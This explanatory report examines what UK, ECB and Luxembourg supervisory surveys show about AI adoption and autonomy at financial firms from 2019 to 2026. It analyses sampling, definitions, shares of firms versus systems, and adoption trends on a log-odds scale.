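# What regulators' surveys show about how fast financial firms adopt AI and how much they let it decide

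## What are supervisory surveys of AI use, and what do they count?

Financial supervisors are public authorities that license banks, insurers, fund managers and payment companies, set rules for them, and check that they stay solvent and treat customers fairly. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, mostly through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave towards customers and markets, and also covers thousands of smaller firms that the PRA does not. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest euro area banks, which it calls significant institutions. Luxembourg's supervisor is the Commission de Surveillance du Secteur Financier (CSSF).

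A supervisory survey is a questionnaire or data return that a regulator sends to firms it oversees. Since 2019, such surveys have become a main source of figures on how much AI financial firms use and how much they let it decide. These firms were using machine learning, meaning programs that derive their rules from data, long before chatbots appeared. Banks use it to score loan applicants and spot stolen cards, and insurers use it to set prices. Very little of this shows up in a firm's accounts, so supervisors ask firms about it.

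Supervisors survey firms about AI for several reasons. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the FCA say they are concerned that AI could weaken individual firms, lead to unfair treatment of consumers, or destabilise the financial system. The FCA says it also publishes the results to demonstrate its commitment to monitoring AI. This purpose matters politically because Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the Bank's plans, which include the next edition of the survey, now run every two years, and a promise to make AI a priority in day-to-day supervision.

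Survey answers rarely lead directly to action against a firm. The UK authorities publish them in anonymised, aggregate form. After the 2019 survey, they set up a forum with industry because the responses suggested a need for more dialogue. Supervisors also have other ways to learn about AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) sets out good and poor practice drawn from supervisory work, industry contacts and its own testing schemes. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes scenario analysis and simulations at the Bank.

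### Three ways of asking

The Bank of England and the FCA sent firms a questionnaire about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, described the latest round as voluntary, and most invited firms did not reply to the first two. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019) gives 106 replies from 287 firms, and its 2022 report of the same title gives 71 from 168.

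In 2019, 81% of the firms approached by the Bank of England responded, compared with 28% of those approached by the FCA; in 2022 the figures were 70% and 21%. A likely reason is that big banks and insurers are in contact with their supervisors all year. The Bank thanked those supervisors in its 2024 report for their help with the survey. Firms without AI may also be less likely to respond because they have less to report. The Bank suggested this in 2019, noting that four firms had left the form incomplete because they didn't use machine learning. Two thirds of that year's respondents did use it. If none of the firms that didn't respond used it, the share among all invited firms would have been about a quarter. The true share was presumably between a quarter and two thirds.

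The choice of invited firms also raised the reported adoption rates. In 2019 the Bank deliberately added some small firms that it considered advanced in machine learning, and the FCA picked the largest and the fastest-growing firms in each sector. This selection helps a regulator see what is coming but gives a poor estimate of the average, and both early reports warn readers not to treat the results as representative of the whole industry. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares the regulators' figure of roughly 75% with a general business survey from early 2025, in which 21% of finance and real estate firms used AI. The plan attributes much of the difference to firm size.

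The authorities encouraged all firms to answer the 2026 survey. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports 196 responses, of which 105 covered the full questionnaire. Only the full questionnaire included the detailed questions about AI agents, so percentages for agents and for AI in general can be based on different sets of firms, even within the same report.

Luxembourg used a similar form and made it compulsory. The CSSF's *New eDesk procedure* (2024), a notice issued when the supervisor launched a joint survey with the country's central bank, told banks, investment firms, payment and e-money institutions and fund managers that the questionnaire "has to be submitted" within seven weeks. Firms with no AI therefore have to say so, and they count in the denominator of the adoption rate, which is the share of responding firms that say they use AI at all. A compulsory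 survey should thus produce a lower adoption rate than a voluntary one, even if the two countries' firms were identical.

The ECB's main instrument is a yearly data return called the short-term exercise, which significant institutions fill in as part of their regular reporting to the supervisor. Some of its lines concern new technology. Because supervised banks must file it, coverage of large banks should be close to complete, but it excludes smaller banks, which national authorities supervise. According to a footnote in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the first year-on-year change in the series compares the 2023 return with a separate digitalisation survey from 2022, so part of that change could come from the switch of instrument.

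That document mainly concerns a third method, the small-sample review. Between May and August 2025, ECB staff held meetings of three to four hours with each of 13 banks from nine countries, working from questions sent in advance. The ECB calls the exercise exploratory, ruled out follow-up with individual banks, and states that the results are the banks' own accounts, not a supervisory assessment. The review cannot yield an adoption rate because the sample is small and the ECB was looking for banks with something to discuss. Ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring, about two thirds of all the significant institutions that reported doing so. However, meetings let supervisors ask what a bank means by its answers. If a bank ticks a box to say that a human is "in the loop", meaning that a person reviews, approves or can override what the AI produces, supervisors can ask what that person actually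 does.

### What counts as AI

The UK series began as a survey of machine learning only. In 2019 the Bank of England treated machine learning as a branch of AI, distinct from rules-based software, in which a programmer specifies in advance what happens in each case. Fraud software, for example, counted as machine learning if it learned from past fraud what size of foreign card payment to block, rather than applying a £5,000 limit set by staff. To be included, a system also had to be live, meaning it supported client interaction, business decisions or transactions.

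In 2022 the authorities defined more precisely which simple methods counted as machine learning. They excluded simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, but included regression with certain refinements, such as shrinkage, which pulls weak effects towards zero to make predictions steadier. As a result, two lenders could forecast loan losses in nearly the same way, but only one would count as a user of machine learning.

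The 2024 questionnaire replaced machine learning with artificial intelligence, defined as "the simulation of human intelligence by machines". The definition also covers computer systems that can perform tasks involving learning, decision-making or problem-solving, and other tasks that previously required human intelligence. Read literally, it could bring some older rules-based software back into scope. The authorities also added questions on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, which produces text, code or images. By 2026 the stated scope explicitly included generative and agentic AI.

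Language models have always been a form of machine learning, so a bank that ran one in 2022 should have reported it. The bigger effects on reported adoption probably come from which tools the questions bring to mind and which tools employees have been given since. Suppose that, of 100 firms surveyed, 60 run fraud or credit models, 15 have only a writing assistant that came with their office software, and 25 have no AI. The adoption rate is 60% if respondents leave out the writing assistant and 75% if they include it, even though the firms are doing the same things in both cases. An assistant that tidies up emails would have been a doubtful case under the 2019 test of supporting clients, decisions or transactions, but it clearly counts in a questionnaire that asks about generative AI by name.

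AI agents are even harder to count consistently. An agent is roughly a system, usually built on a language model, that takes several steps towards a goal with some independence. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, complained in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that "agentic AI" had no consistent definition. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board, found that the label had spread to older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. A workflow tool that the 2019 definition excluded could therefore be reported as an agent in 2026 if its vendor had renamed it and the firm filling in the form accepted the new name.

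### How far a system may act alone

An autonomy level describes how far an AI system may decide or act without a person approving each step. The 2024 survey sorted use cases by their degree of automated decision-making. The two upper categories were semi-autonomous systems, which make a range of decisions themselves but bring in a human for critical or ambiguous ones, and fully autonomous systems. The 2026 survey asked about agents in particular, and DIGIT describes four levels. They are easiest to tell apart through one task, such as dealing with suspicious card payments:

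- Decision support: the system flags a payment and recommends blocking it, and an employee decides.
- Constrained execution: the system blocks payments by itself, but only where they meet conditions that the bank fixed beforehand.
- Conditional autonomy: the system investigates and blocks payments by itself, but must get approval for certain steps, such as freezing a customer's whole account.
- Broad autonomy: the system chooses what to investigate, freezes accounts and writes to customers, with little human involvement at the time.

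A firm can sit at several levels at once, since it may run one agent that only advises and another that acts.

Mills uses a different scale, based on the person's role rather than the machine's. The human starts as an operator who uses AI as a tool, then becomes a collaborator who plans and acts with it, a consultant who guides it while it leads, an approver who signs off key steps, and finally an observer who monitors a system acting within preset limits. The two scales are not interchangeable. Software that blocks payments under fixed conditions, without a person approving each block, sits on the second of the survey's four levels. On Mills's scale it is close to the top level, because staff only watch. The survey's levels mix two things, how wide the system's limits are and when a person steps in. A system with narrow limits that never asks permission has low autonomy by the first measure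 and high autonomy by the second. Anyone comparing "high autonomy" across reports has to check which measure the label refers to.

### Firms, systems and the systems that matter

Most misreadings of these surveys come from mistaking what a percentage is a share of. Some percentages are shares of firms, some are shares of use cases, and some are shares of the use cases that firms rate as highly material. A use case is one application of AI to one task in a firm, though the 2026 survey counts "systems" instead. Materiality is the firm's own rating of how much a system matters. Under the 2024 definition, firms can base this rating on numbers, such as how many customers a model affects or how much money is exposed to it, and on judgement about how far the model informs business decisions or could affect the firm's solvency.

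A hypothetical bank has 40 AI systems. It bought 12 from outside suppliers and built the rest. One of the 40 is fully autonomous. The bank rates five as highly material, three of which it bought.

| Measure | How the bank appears |
|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | One user, the same as a firm with a single chatbot |
| Share of systems bought | 12 of 40, or 30% |
| Share of highly material systems bought | 3 of 5, or 60% |
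| Share of systems that are fully autonomous | 1 of 40, or 2.5% |
| Share of firms with a fully autonomous system | One firm in the "autonomous" column |

Every row is correct, yet the same bank could support opposite headlines. Outside suppliers could be reported as playing a small part or as dominating the most important uses of AI. The bank could also be reported as giving AI almost no autonomy or as another firm that has let AI make decisions.

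When a survey pools firms of different sizes, a share of systems can mostly describe the largest firms. Suppose a survey covers one bank with 40 systems, of which 12 are bought and one is fully autonomous, and nine small firms, each with two bought systems and nothing autonomous. The bank is a tenth of the firms but supplies 69% of the 58 systems. Across all ten firms, 30 systems (52%) are bought. Only one system in 58 (1.7%) is fully autonomous, but one firm in ten (10%) has at least one such system. Real samples are also uneven. In 2024 the median large UK bank reported 39 use cases, against nine for the median respondent.

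The authorities have not always distinguished shares of firms from shares of use cases. The Bank of England's 2022 report said that 83% "of respondents" develop and implement their applications internally, but its 2024 report treated the remaining 17% as a share of use cases. A chart caption in the 2024 report refers to the percentage of firms with automated decision-making, while the text below it counts use cases. The meaning of "using AI" also varies. The 2022 headline figure of 72% covered firms using or developing machine learning, whereas the 2024 report gives 58% as the 2022 figure for firms already using it.

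The count of systems depends on how firms divide up their software. In 2022, firms were instructed to list applications separately if they served different business purposes or were built in significantly different ways. If one of the invented bank's 12 bought systems is an assistant that five departments use for five purposes, the bank could enter it once or five times. Entering it five times raises the total from 40 systems to 44 and the bought share from 30% to 36%. Shares also change when firms add other systems. If the bank adds 20 writing assistants next year, its fully autonomous share falls from 2.5% to 1.7%, even though the autonomous system has not changed.

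None of these measures counts the decisions AI makes. The bank's one autonomous system would be 2.5% of systems whether it screened every customer card payment or reordered printer paper. Only the materiality rating would distinguish the two cases, and the bank assigns that rating itself.

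## How fast has AI use spread among UK financial firms since 2019?

The adoption rate is the simplest of these measures, and all four UK surveys have one. Among the firms that answered the Bank of England and the FCA, 58% used AI in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. In 2019 the rate was about 67%. Read literally, that means a fair number of firms gave up machine learning between 2019 and 2022, which is hard to believe. But the regulators changed both the sample and the question from round to round:

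| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | First half of 2019 | No dates given | No dates given | Closed 31 July 2026 |
| Publication | October 2019 | 11 October 2022 | 21 November 2024 | 26 October 2026 |
| Responses | 106 | 71 | 118 | 196, of which 105 in full |
| What counted | Machine learning in live use | Machine learning, minus simple linear regression | AI, broadly defined | AI, with generative and agentic AI named |
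| Firms using it | 67% | 58% | 75% | 86% |

### Why the 2019 rate is higher than the 2022 rate

The Bank of England's 2019 report found machine learning in live use at two thirds of respondents, though mostly on a small scale. The median firm used it in two business areas, and only 15 firms (14%) had more than ten live applications. Insurers had the highest median, at 7.5 applications, followed by banks at 5.5. The report attributed this partly to size, since more of the insurers and banks in the sample were large.

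The 2019 total of 106 responses may exclude four firms that left the form incomplete because they had no machine learning. The Bank counted 47 responses from its firms and the FCA counted 63 from its own, which makes 110, four more than the total. If the 106 does exclude those four firms, counting them as non-users would lower the 2019 rate to about 64%.

The share of surveyed firms using machine learning fell from 67% in 2019 to 58% in 2022. The Bank of England's 2022 report obscured this fall by comparing the 2019 figure with a headline 72% that included firms still developing machine learning, though it noted that the two samples differed in size and make-up. The 2024 report later split the 72% into 58% already using it (about 41 of 71 firms) and 14% planning to (about ten firms).

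That drop could have happened even if no firm stopped using AI. If the regulators had drawn both samples at random from an unchanged population, samples this small would still differ by nine points or more about one time in four. The FCA also changed how it chose firms. In 2019 it focused on the largest and fastest-growing firms, but in 2022 it used what it called a representative list, plus the firms that had answered before. The Bank approached 17 firms that were still applying for permission to take deposits, and new banks presumably have little data to train models on. The 2022 definition also excluded simple linear regression, which arguably fell under the 2019 wording about programs that fit a model to data.

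Firms that the Bank approached, which tend to be larger, supplied about 43% of the answers in 2019 and 72% in 2022. That change should have pushed the rate up. So the explanations don't fit together neatly, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the nine-point difference. I think the true rate probably changed little in those three years and, as is common with small surveys, neither was precise enough to show the direction.

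The change inside firms was clearer. In 2019, 44% of applications had not yet gone live, compared with 10% in 2022, although the regulators had reworded the question somewhat. Respondents in 2022 reported more than a thousand applications at the two most advanced stages, meaning that a considerable share of a business area used them or that the area depended on them. The adoption rate does not capture this kind of growth, because a firm that goes from two applications to twenty was already counted as a user.

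### The 2024 and 2026 surveys

The 118 firms that answered in 2024 included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks, which answered only for their UK operations. The other 31 were non-bank lenders, investment firms, and firms that run payments or market infrastructure. The Bank of England found that 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks were using AI, compared with 57% of the infrastructure and payments group. It reported the overall figure of 75% as an increase on 2022, without any warning about the comparison.

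The two samples look broadly similar. Banks and insurers made up 74% of respondents in 2024, and firms regulated by the Bank of England, most of them banks and insurers, made up 72% in 2022. The change in definition is a bigger problem for comparing the surveys, because it widened from machine learning to AI in general. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the regulators published that year's report, so many employees first used a chatbot between the two surveys.

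The regulators opened the 2026 survey to any firm. It was due to close on 31 July, according to a notice from the law firm Burges Salmon, so the answers were at least about three months old when the report came out. According to DIGIT, 86% of the 196 respondents used AI. That is roughly 169 users and 27 non-users, compared with about 88 and 30 in 2024. The survey had 78 more respondents than in 2024 and about 80 more AI users, while the number of non-users hardly changed. Either AI use spread, or the open invitation mostly attracted firms that already used it.

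### Whether the smaller gain means a slowdown

The share of firms using AI rose by 17 percentage points between 2022 and 2024 and by 11 points between 2024 and 2026. The smaller second rise is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the share has less room to grow as it nears 100%. A share of 86%, for example, can rise by at most 14 more points.

A fairer unit is the odds, meaning the number of users for each non-user. If $p$ is the adoption rate, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. There were 1.38 users for each non-user in 2022, 3 in 2024 and 6.14 in 2026, so the odds slightly more than doubled each time. Taking the natural logarithm turns equal multiplications into equal steps:

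$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Survey | Rate | Odds | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 67% | 2.0 | 0.69 | |
| 2022 | 58% | 1.38 | 0.32 | −0.37 |
| 2024 | 75% | 3.00 | 1.10 | +0.78 |
| 2026 | 86% | 6.14 | 1.82 | +0.72 |

The log-odds scale suits adoption because new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly while there are few firms to copy, fastest around the middle, and slowly again when few are left to adopt. In the standard version of that curve, the logistic, adoption grows at a speed proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of firms that have adopted, so the log-odds rise in a straight line over time. The UK figures since 2022 fit such a line well. One more step of the same size in log-odds would take the rate to about 93% in 2028, a gain of only seven percentage points.

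The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because three surveys give only two steps. None of the surveys was a random sample, but even if all three had been, the margin of error on each step would be about 0.6 either way, so the pace could have halved or doubled between the two periods. The calculation means that the 17 and the 11 are no longer evidence of a slowdown, but it cannot show that the pace held steady.

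The pattern also depends heavily on the 2022 figure, which comes from the smallest sample. If the true rate that year was still about 67%, as in 2019, the step to 2024 shrinks to about 0.41 and the step to 2026 looks like an acceleration. The choice of starting year matters for the same reason. The odds tripled in the seven years from 2019 but more than quadrupled in the four years from 2022.

The formula also assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI. Many of the 2022 respondents without machine learning told the regulators that it was not a priority, given the size, scope or focus of their business. If 5% of firms never adopt AI, the ceiling would be 95% and the steps would become 0.87 and 0.94, making adoption slightly faster in the later period.

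### How far the mix of firms could explain the rise

According to DIGIT, the regulators cautioned in 2026 that differences in respondents and survey scope limit direct comparisons between years. The 2024 sector figures allow a rough test of how much the differences in respondents matter.

Of the 118 firms in the 2024 sample, about 88 or 89 used AI. They included about 35 of the 37 insurers and international banks (95%) and 53 or 54 of the other 81 firms (about 66%). The overall rate therefore depends on how many firms of each type replied. With the same rates of use in each group, it would have been about 80% if insurers and international banks had made up half of the sample, and about 69% if they had made up a tenth.

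On the log-odds scale, using 80% instead of 75% for 2024 changes the steps to roughly 1.08 and 0.41, which turns the steady pace into a sharp slowdown.

By the same arithmetic, a change in the mix of respondents is very unlikely to explain the whole rise to 86%. If adoption within each group had not changed after 2024, insurers and international banks would have had to make up about 70% of the 2026 respondents, or some 137 of 196 firms, to lift the total to 86%. They made up 31% in 2024. A jump that large is even less likely because the regulators had opened the survey to everyone, including thousands of small firms.

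Willingness to reply is a more serious worry than sector. If a firm that uses AI is three times as likely to reply as one that does not, the odds of AI use among respondents are three times the odds among all the firms invited. Dividing the odds by three turns the published 58%, 75% and 86% into 32%, 50% and 67%. These levels are far lower, but the changes in log-odds between surveys are the same, because a constant factor cancels when one year is subtracted from another. A survey can therefore overstate adoption badly and still measure its pace correctly, provided that the bias stays the same.

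The response bias may have changed in 2026. If users and non-users were equally likely to answer in 2024, but users were twice as likely as non-users to answer in 2026, that change alone would add $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the log-odds. This is nearly all of the 0.72 increase, so the true rate would have stayed at about 75%. An open invitation to a voluntary survey on AI could plausibly have had some such effect.

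However, a further 10% of the 2024 respondents planned to start using AI within three years. If most of them did, a rate in the mid-80s would be unsurprising. Probably only part of the 11-point rise is real adoption, and a list of the firms that answered both surveys would give a better estimate of how much than any adjustment could.

Evidence from outside the regulators' surveys shows more about the level of AI use than about how fast it has spread. In the UK government's survey of early 2025, 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI, only slightly more than the 16% across the whole economy. Across the economy, larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted it.

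### How many systems firms run

Once most surveyed firms report using AI, the number of use cases per firm is more informative than the adoption rate. In 2024 the median was 49 use cases at large international banks, 39 at large UK banks and nine overall. "Large" here meant the PRA's Category 1, the firms whose failure could cause very significant disruption to the financial system. Of the firms using AI, 56% had ten or fewer use cases and 10%, or about nine firms, had more than fifty.

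The share of firms with more than ten AI systems can be roughly compared across years. It was 14% of all respondents in 2019 and about a third in 2024, when it was 44% of firms using AI. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that almost half of firms had ten or fewer systems in 2026. The share with more than ten was therefore between 45% and just over half of respondents, depending on whether the "almost half" includes firms with none.

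Between 2019 and 2024, the adoption rate rose by eight percentage points, while the share of firms with more than ten applications more than doubled. The comparison is inexact because the 2019 figure covers only live machine learning and the later ones cover AI in general. Still, the difference between the two increases is large, and it fits the pattern seen in 2022 of firms doing more with a technology they already had.

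The total number of systems also grew quickly. According to Wraight, firms rated around 7% of their systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, yet the number of such systems rose. For 7% of the new total to exceed 16% of the old one, the new total must be at least 16/7, or about 2.3, times as large. Rounding in the two percentages could lower this minimum to about 2.1.

The number of firms using AI in the sample rose only about 1.9 times over the same period. The average firm using AI must therefore have had at least about a tenth more systems in 2026 than in 2024, and possibly many more. Some of that increase may come from the change in wording from "use cases" to "systems".

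Wraight reports that the ten firms with the most AI systems, about 5% of respondents, held 43% of all the systems reported. If all 169 or so firms using AI supplied a count, the ten had on average about twelve times as many systems each as the others. Most firms now have some AI, but about half have only a handful of systems, so the spread of AI since 2019 looks quite different depending on whether one counts firms or systems.

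### From prediction models to generative AI

In 2024, foundation models made up 17% of all use cases. In 2026, according to DIGIT, generative AI made up 56% of all systems. The two figures describe different categories, so they don't form a single trend. "Foundation model" refers to the large general-purpose model a system is built on, and "generative AI" refers to what a system produces. A bank might use a foundation model only to sort complaints by topic, which generates no text for anyone to read. The overlap between the categories is large, but these surveys don't measure it.

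Firms' labels were also imprecise. In 2024 they reported 17% of use cases as foundation models but only 10% as transformer-based, although nearly all large language models use the transformer network design. Firms may have entered some bought-in language models under another heading, such as third-party or proprietary models, but the mismatch suggests that respondents did not always know what was inside a product.

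Relabelling is unlikely to explain a jump as large as 17% to 56%, though. The most common technique in 2024, at 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Random forests, linear models and clustering methods were also common. Banks use these non-generative tools to estimate whether a borrower will default or a payment is fraudulent.

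Older kinds of AI also grew in number, so generative AI did not grow by replacing them. For every 100 use cases in 2024, 17 were foundation models and 83 were other kinds. The materiality figures imply that the total had grown to at least 230 by 2026. On that lowest estimate, about 129 would be generative and 101 would not, though this treats foundation models and generative AI as the same category. The 2026 sample had two thirds more firms, however, so the number of older systems per firm may well have fallen.

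Firms have also changed what they use AI for. In 2019 the most common uses were detecting money laundering and fraud, along with customer service and marketing. In 2022 the largest areas were customer engagement (28% of applications) and risk management (23%). By 2024 operations and IT was the largest, with 22% of use cases, and by 2026 its share was about 31%, with no other area above 11%. The regulators defined business areas differently over the years, so the early figures are not exactly comparable with the later ones.

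The ten biggest users hold 43% of all systems, which affects all these shares. For example, the published share of systems that were generative in 2026 is 56%. If 80% of the systems at the ten biggest users were generative, the share at all other firms would be about 38%. If the ten had instead kept many older prediction models and only 35% of their systems were generative, the share elsewhere would be about 72%. The published figure therefore doesn't show whether the largest firms or smaller ones are leading the move to generative AI.

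## How fast has it spread among euro area banks and in Luxembourg?

The biggest doubt about the UK figures is that firms could choose whether to answer. This is less of a problem for euro area supervisors, because large banks must file the ECB's data return and Luxembourg's supervisor made its 2024 questionnaire compulsory. By September 2026, more than 90% of the banks that the ECB supervises directly used AI, whereas 28% of financial firms in Luxembourg had an AI system running or under development in mid-2024.

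### The ECB's series from 2022 to 2024

The ECB's series started with a one-off survey in the summer of 2022. According to ECB Banking Supervision's *Take-aways from the horizontal assessment of the survey on digital transformation* (2023), it was the first such data collection to cover the whole euro area supervisory system, which consists of the ECB and national authorities. In a newsletter on the results, ECB Banking Supervision (2023) said 105 large banks had taken part, their answers varied widely, and supervisors still had to talk to the banks before fully validating these self-assessments.

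From 2023 the ECB collected data on digitalisation through its yearly return, the short-term exercise. Its July 2024 report on digitalisation lists the work on those returns alongside ten on-site inspections and targeted reviews of how 21 banks steer their digital projects (ECB Banking Supervision, 2024). Supervisors could therefore check some answers against what they saw inside the bank, but only for a minority of the banks that filed.

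The return covered 107 significant institutions for 2023 and 110 for 2024. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports a "strong increase" in AI use between those two years, including for credit scoring and fraud detection. The number of banks grew by only three, so new entrants can't explain much of the increase unless many banks joined while others left.

The ECB's notes on its 2025 workshops with 13 banks make it possible to work out how common the two uses were. The ten workshop banks with AI credit scoring made up about 67% of all significant institutions that had it in production, and the ten with AI fraud detection made up about 26% of those that had that:

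$$\frac{10}{0.67} \approx 15 \qquad\qquad \frac{10}{0.26} \approx 38$$

If these percentages come from the 2024 return, about 15 of 110 banks (14%) had AI credit scoring in production and about 38 (35%) had AI fraud detection. With numbers this small, a few banks can produce a strong increase. For example, if the number of banks with AI credit scoring rose from ten to 15, that would be a 50% increase, but it would add less than five percentage points to the share of large banks using it.

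The credit-scoring figure also depends heavily on what a bank calls AI. Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a default, from a weighted sum of facts about the borrower. *FinTech and Traditional Banks* (Cometa, 2026), a set of slides giving a seconded supervisory official's personal views, lists logistic regression and scorecards as the usual credit models at traditional banks. If all those banks reported their scorecards as AI, credit scoring would go from an uncommon use to one of the most common without any bank changing its model.

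### The 2026 figures

In February 2026 Pedro Machado, an ECB representative on its Supervisory Board, cited the yearly data collection in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* and said that more than 85% of large banks already used AI in some form (Machado, 2026). Two weeks earlier Cometa had put the share at 88%, which would be about 97 of 110 banks. Neither gives the year of the data. Singh and colleagues were still publishing results for 2024 in November 2025, so the February figures may describe the banks as they were a year or more earlier.

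Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board, gave higher figures in a speech on 22 September, ECB Banking Supervision's *Digital innovation* (2026). She said that more than 90% of supervised banks used AI tools and 85% used generative AI. The ECB went slightly further in a November paper for the euro area's finance ministers, ECB Banking Supervision's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). It wrote that "virtually all banks" integrate AI into their activities and gave Buch's figures in a footnote. With 110 banks, "more than 90%" means that at most ten did not use AI.

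The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), an account of a speech by the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, says that nearly nine in ten significant banks use generative AI. This differs from Buch's 85% by only a few banks, and the difference may be due to rounding.

Machado said adoption was accelerating, but the adoption rate can't confirm this. A move from 88% to just over 90% involves only three or four banks, and a yearly pace can't be calculated without dates for the data. The level at least looks plausible next to the UK's, where 94% of international banks used AI in 2024. Any acceleration since then must be in how much banks do with AI, and Machado's evidence for that is descriptive. He said generative AI is spreading in IT operations such as coding and incident handling, in legal and document work, and in front-line jobs such as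 customer support.

On the figures above, about one in seven large banks had a live AI system for scoring credit in 2024, and none of the 13 workshop banks used generative AI for it. Readers of the November paper could easily conclude that nearly every large bank uses AI to assess borrowers, because the paper illustrates "virtually all" with a list that includes credit assessment, along with fraud detection, document analysis and customer services. Most of the 85% presumably use generative AI to write code, search documents and draft text.

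### Luxembourg's two reviews

Luxembourg's central bank, the Banque centrale du Luxembourg (BCL), and the CSSF have surveyed the country's financial firms about AI twice. Their *Thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers answers from late 2021 and early 2022. Their 2025 review of the same title covers answers from more than three times as many firms, collected in the summer of 2024.

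| | 2021–22 review | 2024 review |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | October 2021 to January 2022 | June to August 2024 |
| Publication | May 2023 | May 2025 |
| Firms approached | 148 | 537 |
| Firms that answered | 138 (93%) | 461 (86%) |
| Types of firm | Banks, payment and e-money institutions | The same, plus investment firms and fund managers |
| Firms using AI | 30% | 28% |
| Use cases reported | 158 | 402 |
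| Use cases in production | 59% | 54% |

The CSSF's press release for the later review, *Second thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the findings as representative of the Luxembourg financial sector. This seems fair. Although one firm in seven did not answer in 2024, the response rate is far above the 42% that the UK authorities got in 2022, and the mix of respondents closely matches the mix of firms approached.

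The headline rates in the two reviews are not directly comparable, because 334 of the 461 firms in the 2024 review were investment firms or fund managers, which use AI less and which the earlier review left out. This difference may explain why the headline rate fell slightly over the two and a half years in which ChatGPT became widely known. The 2024 questionnaire offered each firm three options: concrete use cases in production or development, experiments under way or planned within 12 months, or no plans for the next 12 months.

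| Type of firm | Answers | Concrete use cases | Experimenting or about to | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment institutions | 16 | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| E-money institutions | 8 | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| Banks | 103 | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| Fund managers | 261 | 24% | 27% | 49% |
| Investment firms | 73 | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| All | 461 | 28% | 22% | 50% |

The high percentages in the top two rows are based on only 24 firms. Each e-money institution, a firm that issues electronic money such as prepaid balances, accounts for more than 12 percentage points in its row. Fund managers are much more numerous, and more of them were experimenting with AI than had a concrete use case.

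### Banks compared with banks

BCL and CSSF compared only the types of firm that both reviews covered. On that basis, the share of firms using AI rose from 30% (41 or 42 of 138) to 43% (about 54 of 127).

Payment and e-money institutions, which use AI more than banks do, made up 15% of this group in 2021–22 and 19% in 2024. With the earlier mix, the 2024 adoption rates would put overall adoption at about 42%, so the change in mix accounts for only about one point of the 13-point rise.

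Among banks alone, the AI adoption rate was 38% in 2024. The earlier rate must have been below the 30% average, because BCL and CSSF reported in 2023 that banks used AI less than payment and e-money institutions did. It can't have been lower than about 17%, which would be the banks' rate if all 21 payment and e-money institutions used AI. Adoption among banks therefore rose by between eight and 21 points. If half of those 21 institutions used AI, the banks' rate started at about 26% and rose by 11 or 12 points.

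This holds even if none of the 21 banks that did not answer in 2024 used AI. The rate for all 124 banks approached would then be 31%, slightly above the highest rate possible for the banks that answered in 2021–22.

A better reason for doubt is that the question's wording changed. In 2021–22 firms said whether they were already using AI, but in 2024 they could choose the top option even if their only system was still in development. BCL and CSSF also moved firms up from "experimenting" if they had listed a use case already in production, a sensible correction that could only raise the rate. Both changes would exaggerate the increase, though perhaps not by much, since many of the use cases listed in 2021–22 were also in development and some firms evidently read "using" loosely from the start. A real rise of around ten percentage points among banks seems the best guess.

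The two reports were published two years apart, but their surveys were conducted more than two and a half years apart, because the first report took 16 months to appear. Dividing the 13-point rise by the gap between publications would overstate the yearly pace by nearly a third.

The odds that a bank or payment firm in Luxembourg used AI rose by a factor of about 1.7, from about 0.43 users for each non-user to 0.74. The UK odds slightly more than doubled in less time, between 2022 and 2024, so adoption there looks faster. But if the UK's 2022 figure is taken as 67% instead of the doubtful 58%, its odds rose by a factor of only 1.5 in about two years, almost exactly Luxembourg's yearly pace.

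### Generative AI supplied most of the growth

In 2021–22, 25% of respondents used machine learning, the main kind of AI in use. Generative AI did not feature because the fieldwork ended before ChatGPT came out. In 2024, among the same types of firm, about 36 of 127 (28%) listed a use case with machine learning and about 43 (34%) listed one with generative AI. Overall AI use rose by 13 points, while machine learning rose by about three. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 counts include experiments and leave out firms that skipped the optional pages on use cases. But the difference is large, which suggests that most of Luxembourg's new AI users since 2022 took up generative tools.

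The wider sample leans the same way. Across all 461 firms, 28% reported at least one generative use case and 12% at least one with machine learning. Generative AI was much less settled, however. Firms reported the stage of each use case, and could assign one use case to several technologies:

| Technology | Use cases | In production | In development | Experimental | Share in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
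| Generative AI | 245 | 114 | 33 | 98 | 47% |
| Natural language processing | 122 | 64 | 13 | 45 | 52% |
| Machine learning | 113 | 89 | 7 | 17 | 79% |

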